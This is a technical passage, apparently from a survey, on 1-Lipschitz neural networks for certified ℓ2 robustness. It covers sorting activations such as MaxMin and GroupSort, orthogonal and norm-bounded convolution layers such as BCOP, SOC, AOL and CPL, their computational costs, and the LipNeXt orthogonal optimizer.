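The norm-constrained ReLU network with two hidden units could only produce |x|/2. With MaxMin, two units are enough for the full function. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1)/√2, which sends x to (x, −x)/√2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, giving (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The second weight matrix is the row (1, −1)/√2, and its output is

|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

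Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the layer bound is 1, the true Lipschitz constant. At x = −1, the gradient starts as the row (0.707, −0.707). MaxMin has swapped the pair, so the gradient becomes (−0.707, 0.707), and multiplying by the column (0.707, −0.707) gives −1, the correct slope. For the score difference |x| − 1, the certified radius at x = 0 rises from 0.5 to 1, the true distance to the boundary.

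ReLU fell short because it discards the negative part of its input, which MaxMin can keep. If one of MaxMin's two inputs is x and the other is fixed at 0, its outputs are max(x, 0), which is ReLU(x), and min(x, 0), which is the negative part. Adding the zero input and later ignoring the second output doesn't raise any matrix norm, so a norm-constrained MaxMin network can compute everything that a norm-constrained ReLU network can.

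Huster and colleagues proved that with weights constrained in ℓ∞, no ReLU network of any depth can represent a multiple of |x| larger than |x|/2. MaxMin also removes this limit. The column (1, −1), which has ℓ∞ norm 1, maps x to (x, −x). MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|), and the row (1, 0), also of norm 1, selects |x|.

### Sorting as folding

Sorting a pair amounts to taking one absolute value in rotated coordinates. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give a short proof. Rotating the pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives

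((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

Taking the absolute value of the first coordinate turns it into |a − b|/√2. Rotating back gives

(a + b + |a − b|)/2 and (a + b − |a − b|)/2,

which are the larger and the smaller of a and b. For the pair (2, 5), the rotation gives (−3, 7)/√2, the absolute value changes this to (3, 7)/√2, and the rotation back gives (5, 2).

MaxMin folds the plane along the diagonal a = b, like a sheet of paper. The half where b is larger lands on the half where a is larger, so points from the two halves coincide. Folding doesn't stretch or shrink the paper, so the slope of a function drawn on it stays the same. Orthogonal weight matrices and biases turn and shift the space before each fold, so the crease can lie anywhere.

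A network can use these folds to turn a complicated function into a simple one. Consider the W-shaped function | |x| − 1 |, which has four straight pieces with slopes of −1, 1, −1 and 1. Folding the number line at 0 lays its left half over its right half, and folding again at 1 lays the two remaining pieces over each other. All four pieces now lie on a single ray, and the output is the distance from its end. Anil and colleagues give a similar example in which three folds reduce a surface made of two square pyramids to a linear function. Each further fold can double the number of pieces, all with slope 1 or −1, whereas a norm-constrained ReLU network has at most one such piece.

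Conversely, a network with absolute values as its activations can compute MaxMin. It first adds a constant B to the coordinate (a + b)/√2, large enough to keep the sum positive, so that the absolute value doesn't change it. After the rotation back, each of the two outputs is too large by B/√2, which the next bias subtracts. (The formula in the 2019 paper instead subtracts √2 · B from the first output only, which gives the wrong values.) MaxMin and the absolute value are therefore equally expressive on bounded inputs under ℓ2 constraints. The construction doesn't carry over to ℓ∞ constraints, because the rotation matrix has ℓ∞ norm √2.

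### Does the group size matter?

MaxMin and FullSort can also reproduce each other. Adding biases that keep the pairs apart makes FullSort sort only within pairs. For example, adding (10, 10, 0, 0) to (3, −1, 2, 5) gives (13, 9, 2, 5). FullSort turns this into (13, 9, 5, 2), and subtracting the biases leaves (3, −1, 5, 2), which is MaxMin's output. The gap between the biases of neighbouring pairs must be at least twice the largest absolute value in the layer. Anil and colleagues require only half that gap, which is too small if some values are negative.

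Conversely, several MaxMin layers can perform a full sort by repeatedly comparing neighbours, as bubble sort does. Starting from (3, −1, 2, 5), the first layer orders the two outer pairs to give (3, −1, 5, 2). The second orders the middle pair to give (3, 5, −1, 2), and the third orders the outer pairs again to give (5, 3, 2, −1). The weights between these layers only rearrange values, so they satisfy the norm constraint for every p. The number of layers grows with the number of values, so FullSort may need far fewer layers for the same function.

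Anil and colleagues nevertheless report that FullSort is harder to train, but they do not explain why. In their MNIST comparison, each network had three layers of 1,024 hidden units. With orthogonal weights, FullSort's test error was 2.06%, compared with 1.25% for MaxMin and 1.43% for groups of four. With unconstrained training, the errors were 3.53% for FullSort and 1.47% for MaxMin. FullSort had the highest error of the five activations under all seven training methods they tried. Chernodub and Nowicki had predicted that large groups would overfit, but whether these networks overfitted the training data or fitted it badly can't be determined from test errors alone.

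A plausible reason is that FullSort's output is the same for every ordering of its inputs, so it doesn't preserve which unit produced each value. If one unit responds to a loop in a digit and another to a vertical stroke, the next layer receives both values with nothing to identify which unit each came from, unless training has found biases that keep the two units' values in separate ranges. The tenth-largest value may also come from a different unit for each image, so the gradient through its weight goes to a different unit each time. In MaxMin, each output can come from only two units.

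Sorting n values in groups of k takes on the order of n · log k steps. Anil and colleagues found this time negligible compared with the rest of training, and they add that a dedicated implementation of MaxMin can be as fast as ReLU.

### The experiments of 2019

The cone experiment, in which a network must separate the centre of a sphere from its surface, shows how much the activation can matter. With 512 input dimensions and seven layers, ReLU reached 0.49 out of a possible 1, MaxMin 0.88 and FullSort 1.00. With three layers, MaxMin fell to 0.72, while FullSort still reached 1.00.

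FullSort's perfect result surprised Anil and colleagues, but a network can achieve it in a simple way. It sorts the 512 coordinates of the input from largest to smallest and takes their inner product with a fixed row of length 1 whose entries are in the same order. In 512 dimensions, the sorted coordinates of random points on the sphere are nearly the same for every point, so a row that matches them gives an output within about 1% of the distance from the centre. The task suits FullSort unusually well because sorting loses only the original order of the coordinates, which doesn't affect a point's distance from the centre but does matter for recognizing digits.

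Anil and colleagues also estimated the Wasserstein distance between real images and images from a generative network. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. By a duality theorem, it also equals the largest difference that a 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average outputs on the two collections. The cone task is an instance of this problem with a known answer. Apart from sampling error, a network guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz can't overestimate the distance, so every estimate is a lower bound and a higher one is closer to the true value.

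They first trained a generative network on each dataset and froze it. They then trained separate three-layer networks, each 720 units wide, to maximize the difference in average output. Some used spectral normalization and others orthonormal weights.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalization | MNIST, orthonormal | CIFAR-10, spectral normalization | CIFAR-10, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
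| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

On MNIST with orthonormal weights, the estimated distance was 1.40 with ReLU and 2.31 with sorting in groups of nine. The true distance is unknown but at least about 2.31, so ReLU captured at most 61% of it. The weights matter as much as the activation: ReLU with orthonormal weights did slightly better on MNIST than MaxMin with spectral normalization. With orthonormal weights, sorting in groups of two gives most of the gain over ReLU, and increasing the group size from four to nine added nothing on MNIST.

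Both tasks reward a slope of 1 everywhere, so they exaggerate the benefit for a classifier. On MNIST with orthogonal weights, that benefit was only 0.29 percentage points of test error. Without a Lipschitz constraint, MaxMin had no advantage on CIFAR-10. A large residual network with ordinary training reached 94.57% accuracy with MaxMin and 95.29% with ReLU.

### Learning where to fold

MaxMin always folds along the diagonal. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, let training choose the crease. Their Householder activation takes a vector v of length 1 and computes

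σ(z) = z if v · z > 0, and z − 2(v · z)v otherwise.

The second case reflects z across the plane perpendicular to v. On that plane v · z is zero, so the two cases agree and the function is continuous. In practice the function acts on pairs of values, with v = (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2)) and a learned angle θ for each pair of channels. Training starts at θ = 90°, where the function is MaxMin.

They also proved that reflections are unavoidable. Suppose a continuous activation applies the orthogonal matrix Q₁ on one side of a plane through the origin and a different orthogonal matrix Q₂ on the other. By continuity, the two matrices must agree on the plane, so they can differ only in where they send the unit vector v perpendicular to it. Both must send v to a unit vector perpendicular to the image of the plane, so to either Q₁v or −Q₁v. Since the matrices are different, Q₂ must send v to −Q₁v, which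 means that it reflects in the plane before applying Q₁. In GroupSort, each crease is where two values swap positions, and a swap is also a reflection.

Singla and colleagues also describe activations with several creases that meet at one point of the plane. These are continuous only if alternate angles between neighbouring creases add up to 180°, which is also the condition for folding paper flat around a point.

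A learned angle doesn't let a fully connected network with orthogonal weights compute anything new. Turning the crease has the same effect as rotating the pair before MaxMin and rotating it back afterwards, and the neighbouring weight matrices can do both. Any benefit must then come from easier training. The results for convolutional networks fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 changed as follows:

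| Layers | MaxMin | Householder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.18% | 60.12% |
| 15 | 61.36% | 61.92% |
| 20 | 61.87% | 61.76% |
| 30 | 59.06% | 59.90% |
| 40 | 54.39% | 58.12% |

The largest gain was at 40 layers, where the original network performed worse than its shallower versions. The best MaxMin and Householder networks differ by only 0.05 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the best Householder network scored 0.78 points higher than the best MaxMin network when both used the same kind of last layer.

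### Activations for single units

Other successors return to elementwise activations but give up monotonicity. The N-activation of Prach and Lampert has two learned thresholds, θ₁ ≤ θ₂, and three pieces:

- x − 2θ₁ if x is at most θ₁,
- −x if x is between θ₁ and θ₂,
- x − 2θ₂ if x is at least θ₂.

The N-shaped function rises, falls and rises again, with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere. No MaxMin network with weight matrices of norm at most 1 can produce this shape on the whole number line. For very large x, MaxMin puts the faster-growing value of each pair first, and for very negative x it puts the slower-growing one first. The layer's values therefore move in different directions at the two ends of the line, and later layers can't bring these directions back together without reducing the size of the slope below 1. The directions match only if both values in every pair grow at the same rate,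 but then their order never changes and MaxMin does nothing.

This limitation doesn't apply when inputs are bounded. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the N-activation equals | |x + 1| − 2 | − 1 for every x ≥ −3, which MaxMin can compute using two absolute values. For images, whose pixel values are bounded, MaxMin can therefore also represent this function, and the N-activation only saves layers.

Learned linear splines, the approach of Ducotterd and colleagues, leave even more to training. The activation is a chain of straight segments between fixed points t₁, t₂, … on the input axis, and training chooses its heights c₁, c₂, … at these points, subject to

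|cₖ₊₁ − cₖ| ≤ tₖ₊₁ − tₖ.

This keeps every slope of the spline between −1 and 1. The spline can take the shape of ReLU, the absolute value or an N-activation, or have gentler slopes where those suit the task. However, each activation needs extra parameters, and the gradient is not guaranteed to keep its length.

Hu and colleagues chose something simpler for LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz architecture that they scaled to two billion parameters. Their β-Abs activation replaces a fraction β of a layer's values with their absolute values and passes on the rest unchanged:

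β-Abs(x)ᵢ = |xᵢ| if i ≤ βd, and xᵢ otherwise,

where d is the number of values. It needs no comparisons between units. With β = 0.5, it is MaxMin without the two rotations, which the neighbouring orthogonal matrices can supply. Changing β makes the layer more or less nonlinear, a choice that MaxMin doesn't offer.

They compared the options in a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters. Certified accuracy is again at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

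| Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% | 56.9% | 43.5% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 43.2% |

The default, β = 0.75, beats MaxMin by 0.5 or 0.6 points in every column, which is 50 to 60 of the 10,000 test images. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so part of this gain may be chance. MaxMin and β = 0.5 can represent the same functions, so the difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points between them gives some idea of how large chance effects are. Taking the absolute value of every coordinate, which Chernodub and Nowicki had ruled out in 2016, scores at most 0.4 points lower than MaxMin.

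In current networks, the exact form of an activation matters little as long as it preserves the gradient's norm. Halving the width of the same LipNeXt model lowers its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 71.2%, more than any change of activation in the table does.

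## Weight layers with a bounded norm

An orthogonal weight matrix doesn't stay orthogonal under ordinary training, because each step adds a correction to the weights and the resulting matrix can stretch some vectors. For example, if a correction adds 0.1 to one diagonal entry of an identity matrix, the largest singular value rises to 1.1. Twenty such layers have a Lipschitz bound of 6.7, so the certified radius for a given margin is 6.7 times smaller than with orthogonal layers.

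Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where the constraint acts: in the loss function, in a formula that produces the weights, or in the optimizer. Parseval networks, from 2017, use the loss function. They add the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² here means the sum of the squares of all entries. The penalty is zero only if the columns of W are orthonormal, but the rest of the loss can pull the weights elsewhere. Anil and colleagues report that such networks usually train with a very small β, for example 0.0003. One correction step with this β moves a singular value of 0.5 to only 0.5001. In their MNIST experiments, some matrices remained far from orthonormal, although the penalty still had a useful regularizing effect. To certify such a network, one has to measure the norms after training, and they may exceed 1.

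Most 1-Lipschitz layers guarantee the norm bound by computing their weights as W = Φ(θ), where θ is a matrix of free parameters and Φ is a map whose outputs all satisfy the bound. Backpropagation passes through Φ, so an ordinary optimizer can update θ without restriction. Each training step takes more computation because it must evaluate and differentiate Φ in every layer. After training, one can usually compute W once and discard θ.

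An optimizer can also keep W itself orthogonal, with an update rule that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. LipNeXt does this.

### Dense layers

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix W by an estimate of its spectral norm, which it computes by power iteration. Power iteration multiplies a vector v by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases the share of v that lies in the direction W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

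For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose singular values are √45 and √5, power iteration from v = (1, 0) gives the estimates 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, while the true norm is 6.7082. The estimates approach the norm from below, so dividing the matrix by the estimate after a few iterations leaves its norm slightly above 1. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, saves time by starting from the vector found in the previous training step.

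After the division, the singular values of this matrix are 1 and 1/3. A gradient in the weaker direction still loses two thirds of its length. Björck orthonormalization, an algorithm from 1971 that Anil and colleagues adopted, raises the smaller singular value as well. Its simplest version repeats the step

W ← (3/2) · W − (1/2) · WWᵀW.

The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ writes a matrix as an orthogonal matrix, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another orthogonal matrix. In these terms WWᵀW equals UΣ³Vᵀ, so the step leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value s to

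1.5s − 0.5s³.

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Near 1, each step reduces a shortfall of e to about 1.5e², so the next value is 0.999999. The matrix converges to UVᵀ, the closest orthonormal matrix to the starting matrix.

A singular value of 3 becomes −9 after one step and then grows in magnitude without limit, so Anil and colleagues first scale the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. A very small value grows by a factor of only 1.5 per step at first, and 0.01 needs 14 steps to come within 0.001 of 1. Dividing by the spectral norm instead of a cruder upper bound therefore saves steps, because it shrinks the singular values less.

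They found that about 15 steps were enough but too slow for wide layers, so they ran two or three steps during training and 15 or more at the end. Stopping early still leaves the layer 1-Lipschitz in exact arithmetic, because the formula maps every s between 0 and 2 to a number between −1 and 1. However, the layer then shrinks some directions.

Other maps start from a skew-symmetric matrix, which is one with Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix θ supplies one, since θ − θᵀ changes sign when transposed. The exponential

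exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is then orthogonal. Transposing every term gives exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A), and a real square matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. In two dimensions, the matrix with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) has as its exponential the rotation by t radians. The exponential produces only rotations, never reflections, and a computer has to cut the series off somewhere.

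The Cayley transform needs no series. It computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse of I + A always exists because a skew-symmetric A sends each x to a vector perpendicular to x. So (I + A)x has squared length ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖², which is positive for any nonzero x. The transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Since I + A and I − A commute, the factors in QᵀQ cancel and leave I. In the two-dimensional example, Q rotates by 2 · arctan(t), which never reaches 180°.

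### Why an orthogonal kernel is not enough

A convolution applies the same small array of weights, the kernel, to every patch of k × k pixels in an image. If each pixel has c channels before and after the convolution, one can write the kernel as a matrix with c rows and k²c columns that turns a patch into one output pixel. Björck's algorithm can make the rows of this matrix orthonormal, so that it doesn't stretch any patch. But because the patches overlap, the convolution as a whole can still stretch the image.

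A convolution whose kernel has Euclidean norm 1 can still fail to be 1-Lipschitz or gradient norm preserving. For example, on a ring of four pixels with one channel, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) maps the signal (1, 1, 1, 1) to (√2, √2, √2, √2), which multiplies its norm by √2, and maps (1, −1, 1, −1) to zero.

Dividing the kernel by k restores the bound. No output pixel has a larger norm than its patch, and each input pixel appears in at most k² patches, so the undivided convolution stretches an image by a factor of at most k. However, a 3 × 3 kernel that copies each pixel already has norm 1, and the division would reduce that to 1/3. Li and colleagues note that such bounds push training towards convolutions with small Lipschitz constants.

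### Orthogonal convolutions

Li and colleagues instead built kernels from steps that clearly preserve length, a method called block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP). Its building block is a projector, a symmetric matrix P with P² = P. P keeps the part of a vector in some subspace and deletes the rest, while I − P keeps what P deletes. The kernel [P, I − P] splits each pixel's channel vector into these two parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. With two channels, for example, it could leave the first in place and shift the second by one pixel. The two parts that meet at a pixel are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add and the total squared length stays the same.

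BCOP mixes the channels with one orthogonal matrix and then chains k − 1 vertical and k − 1 horizontal steps of this kind. Their product is a single k × k kernel, which the network applies like any other. Building a 3 × 3 kernel takes five matrices, each of which first goes through Björck's algorithm.

A projector's rank, the dimension of the subspace it keeps, is a whole number, so small training steps can't change it. Li and colleagues proved that orthogonal convolutions with n channels and 2 × 2 kernels fall into at least 2(n + 1)² disconnected pieces, which is 8,450 for 64 channels, and gradient-based training stays in the piece where it starts. BCOP therefore fixes every rank at half the number of channels. Li and colleagues also proved that doubling the channels makes up for this restriction, because a single piece with 2n channels can reproduce every n-channel convolution of this construction,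 though it needs four times the parameters. In two dimensions, the construction still misses some orthogonal convolutions.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, applied the exponential to convolutions, and their layer is known as SOC. A convolution is a linear map, so a large matrix J represents it. They proved that flipping a kernel in both spatial directions and exchanging its input and output channels transposes J. Subtracting the flipped kernel from the original therefore gives a skew-symmetric J. In one dimension with one channel, (a, b, c) flips to (c, b, a), and the difference is (a − c, 0, c − a). With L for this new kernel and ⋆ for convolution, the layer computes

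x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2 + L⋆L⋆L⋆x/6 + …

without ever writing down J. Unlike the Fourier-based layers below, SOC doesn't need an image that wraps around at its edges.

Singla and Feizi also proved that keeping only the first k terms of the series gives an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, which is 0.0000024 for a norm of 1.8 and 12 terms. Limiting the norm also limits how far the layer can turn a vector, here to 1.8 radians, or about 103°. They proved that with a limit of π, the exponential can still produce every orthogonal matrix it could produce without a limit.

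SOC trains faster than BCOP. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Singla and Feizi reported 54.6% less training time, with certified accuracy 3.91 points higher. But each term of the series requires another convolution of the input. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) reports that implementations normalize J to a norm of 1 and use 5 terms in training, for an error of at most 1/120, and 12 terms afterwards. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) showed that the gradient for the weights needs only one convolution, however many terms the forward pass uses. Boissin and colleagues multiply the series out into one larger kernel after each update. This saves more memory than time, because software runs small kernels much more efficiently than large ones.

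Another group of layers uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution multiplies the c channel values of each wave by that wave's own c × c complex matrix. The transform preserves length up to a fixed factor, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all these matrices preserve length. Ensuring this is possible with any method for constructing orthogonal dense matrices that also works for complex numbers, applied to each frequency separately.

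The Cayley layer applies the Cayley transform at each frequency. The LOT layer (layer-wise orthogonal training) computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), which sets every singular value to 1. It finds the inverse square root by iterating on two matrices, Y, starting at VᵀV, and Z, starting at I. Y converges to the square root and Z to the inverse square root, although Prach and colleagues write that Y converges to the inverse square root. The singular values of the product VZ follow the same sequence as in Björck's algorithm. For example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869.

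The block reflector layer (BRO), which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids iteration. Brau and colleagues give its map as

I − 2 · θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

The matrix P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects onto the column space of θ, so the map I − 2P reverses the part of a vector inside that space and keeps the rest. This map is orthogonal because it is symmetric and its own inverse, since (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I. θ needs fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square θ would always give −I. The formula requires inverting only the small matrix θᵀθ.

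Fourier-based layers are exact, but they need more computation as the image grows. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, each with its own matrix. The resulting kernels also cover the whole image, so each layer usually has to transform the data to the frequency domain and back, even after training.

### Layers with a norm of at most 1

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers give up exact orthogonality for a cheap bound. Let P now be any matrix and G = PᵀP, whose entries are the inner products of the columns of P. AOL divides column i by the square root of the sum of |Gᵢⱼ| over all j. With D for the diagonal matrix of these factors, the product PD has norm at most 1. To see this, take any vector z and let x = Dz. Since ab is never more than (a² + b²)/2,

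‖Px‖² = Σ Gᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ| (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ xᵢ² Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| = ‖z‖².

The last step holds because D was chosen to cancel the inner sum. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), G has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Each row of G sums to 45, so AOL divides the matrix by √45, as spectral normalization does. If a matrix has orthonormal columns, AOL leaves it unchanged.

For convolutions, the inner products depend only on the kernel, so convolving the kernel with itself once computes them all. The bound doesn't depend on an iterative method converging. Hu and colleagues give the AOL formula with the exponent −1 instead of −1/2, which would turn the matrix 0.1 · I, which already satisfies the norm bound, into 10 · I.

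The convex potential layer (CPL) adds its input back to its output. It computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. For two inputs that differ by d, the values after the activation differ by SWd, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, because σ never decreases and its slope is at most 1. The outputs of the layer therefore differ by

(I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀSW) d.

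The matrix WᵀSW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and ReLU need not reduce its slope. With a single weight of 1 and no bias, the layer is the earlier residual network for −|x|.

CPL needs power iteration for ‖W‖. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL, where SDP stands for semidefinite programming) replaces that one number with the factors of AOL:

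x − 2WᵀD²σ(Wx + b).

D comes from applying AOL to Wᵀ, so WᵀD has norm at most 1. The argument for CPL therefore also applies here. The full version also learns a positive factor for each hidden unit.

AOL, CPL and SLL could reduce the gradient norm at every layer, but Hu and colleagues report that all three are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

Most other methods combine or vary these ideas. In the table, c is again the number of channels and k is the kernel width.

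| Method | Formula or construction | Exactness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR (dense) | W = QR with R upper triangular; keep Q | orthogonal up to rounding | orthogonalizes one column after another; order c³ |
| Cholesky (dense) | WWᵀ = LLᵀ with L lower triangular; use L⁻¹W | orthogonal up to rounding and a small stabilizing term | one factorization and one triangular solve; order c³ |
| Reshaped kernel | orthonormal rows in the c × k²c matrix, divided by k | norm at most 1, usually not orthogonal | Björck steps on the kernel |
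| Singular value clipping | adjusts the singular values of the whole convolution | approximate | many expensive iterations |
| Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) | merges a BCOP kernel with a reshaped kernel | orthogonal | at most 1.13 times the running time of a plain convolution on ImageNet |
| Sandwich | √2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with A and B from a Cayley transform and Ψ diagonal | norm at most 1 | Fourier transforms for convolutions |

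Boissin and colleagues provide AOC as the default convolution in their library. AOC can skip pixels as it moves over the image, which the original BCOP layer could not do directly. The figure of 1.13 comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it applies to images of realistic size.

### What the layers cost

Prach and colleagues compared seven layers in 2024. Newer networks are more accurate, but the computing requirements they measured still explain why some layers are hard to scale up. They trained each layer in the same network design with MaxMin, in four sizes from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. Every model had the same training time on one A100 graphics processor, up to 24 hours, so models with slower layers trained on fewer images.

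The table gives the leading terms of the complexity for images of s × s pixels, where t is the number of iterations. The last column is the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 after 24 hours of training, for the best of the four sizes.

| Layer | Work on the input | Extra work on the weights in training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training, 12 afterwards | c²k²t | 66.3% |
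| CPL | 2 convolutions | s²c²k² | 65.2% |
| LOT | Fourier transforms and matrix products | 4s²c³t | 64.6% |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | c³k⁴ | 62.8% |
| AOL | 1 convolution | c³k⁴ | 61.5% |
| BCOP | 1 convolution | c³kt + c³k³ | 61.5% |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and matrix products | s²c³ | 61.1% |

For a 3 × 3 kernel and 32 × 32 pixels, the work on the weights is roughly 81c³ for AOL, 1,024c³ for Cayley and, with the usual ten iterations, 41,000c³ for LOT. The measurements agreed with these formulas. CPL trained only slightly slower than an unconstrained convolution and SOC took about three times as long, while Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower. The largest LOT model didn't fit into 80 GB of memory. After training, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as plain convolutions because their kernels had already been computed.

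Even with a fixed time budget, the slow layers SOC and LOT were among the most accurate. Prach and colleagues found that how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged predicted accuracy better than speed did. SOC, CPL and SLL contain x as a separate term and generally did best. AOL and LOT start training as the identity and came next. BCOP and Cayley do neither. They also looked for vanishing gradients in the layers that can shrink gradients and found no sign of them, which fits the observation that these layers become nearly orthogonal.

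The ranking depended on the dataset. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, CPL led with 82.4%, and BCOP and AOL, at about 80%, overtook SOC at 78.4%. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for most purposes, SOC where time and memory are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where the finished network must be fast. Their advice applies to the implementations of the time; the 13% overhead of AOC, for instance, is far below what they measured for BCOP in training.

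### LipNeXt: training without a map or a kernel

LipNeXt avoids the cost of a map by updating orthogonal matrices directly. Suppose X is orthogonal and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X. The matrix XᵀG has a symmetric part, which would stretch X, and a skew-symmetric part

S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

which only rotates it. The optimizer discards the symmetric part and sets

X ← X · exp(−ηS),

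where η is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Other optimizers of this kind use a Cayley transform or take the closest orthogonal matrix after an ordinary step. LipNeXt also adapts the step size entry by entry, as the common optimizer Adam does. The pseudocode of Hu and colleagues leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ at this point and so exponentiates a matrix that usually isn't skew-symmetric, but their equations include it.

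Computing an exact exponential for every matrix at every step would be too slow. Hu and colleagues observed that large models train with step sizes of around 0.001, so the matrix in the exponential is small and a few terms of the series suffice. They measure its size A by the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- below 0.05, they stop after the squared term,
- from 0.05 to 0.25, after the cubed term,
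- from 0.25 to 1, after the fourth power,
- from 1 upwards, they compute the full exponential.

An update then adds at most five matrix multiplications. SOC can't use this shortcut because it exponentiates the parameters themselves instead of a single step, and the parameters don't become small.

The shortened series produces a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. The shortest series lengthens some vectors by up to 2 parts in 10 million per update, and such errors build up over thousands of updates. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and projects X onto the closest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ. To average out erratic steps, the optimizer also returns to an earlier X at regular intervals and applies half the sum of the updates since then. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without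 the projection and to 72.4% without the averaging.

This optimizer works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore has no kernels. What it uses instead is based on a theorem about single-channel convolutions on an image that wraps around at its edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

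Convolution with a kernel (a, b, c) on a long row of pixels preserves distances only if the kernel has Euclidean norm 1 and is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. After a shift by two pixels, only a and c overlap, so ac = 0. If c is zero, a shift by one pixel requires ab = 0, and if a is zero, it requires bc = 0, so in both cases only one entry can be nonzero.

Hu and colleagues state their theorem too generally, because it fails if the kernel is as large as the image. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances. Their proof uses only the sum of the entries and the sum of their squares, and both also equal 1 for this kernel. The exception hardly matters in practice, because kernels are much smaller than images.

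A LipNeXt block first adds a learned number to each pixel position and multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, leaves the rest in place, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The block ends with another orthogonal matrix, a bias and the β-Abs activation. The shifts only rearrange values and the matrices are orthogonal, so the linear part of the block preserves length exactly. Like a step of BCOP, the block splits each channel vector into perpendicular parts and moves some of them to neighbouring pixels, but R determines the parts. After the last block, the network takes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all pixels, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

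Without the shifts, the blocks can't combine information from different pixels, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about position. The learned numbers for each position help provide that information. Without these numbers, filling the edges with zeros worked slightly better than wrapping around (72.4% against 72.1%), probably because the zeros reveal where the edges are. Wrapping around was better once the numbers were included (73.2% against 72.6%).

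Hu and colleagues compared the ImageNet training times of LipNeXt, BRONet (a network of BRO layers) and LiResNet on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. LiResNet estimates its layers' norms by power iteration and penalizes their product in the loss.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers used in training | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 32-bit | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | complex, at a cost similar to 64-bit | 10.5 |
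| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 16-bit | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 16-bit | 17.8 |

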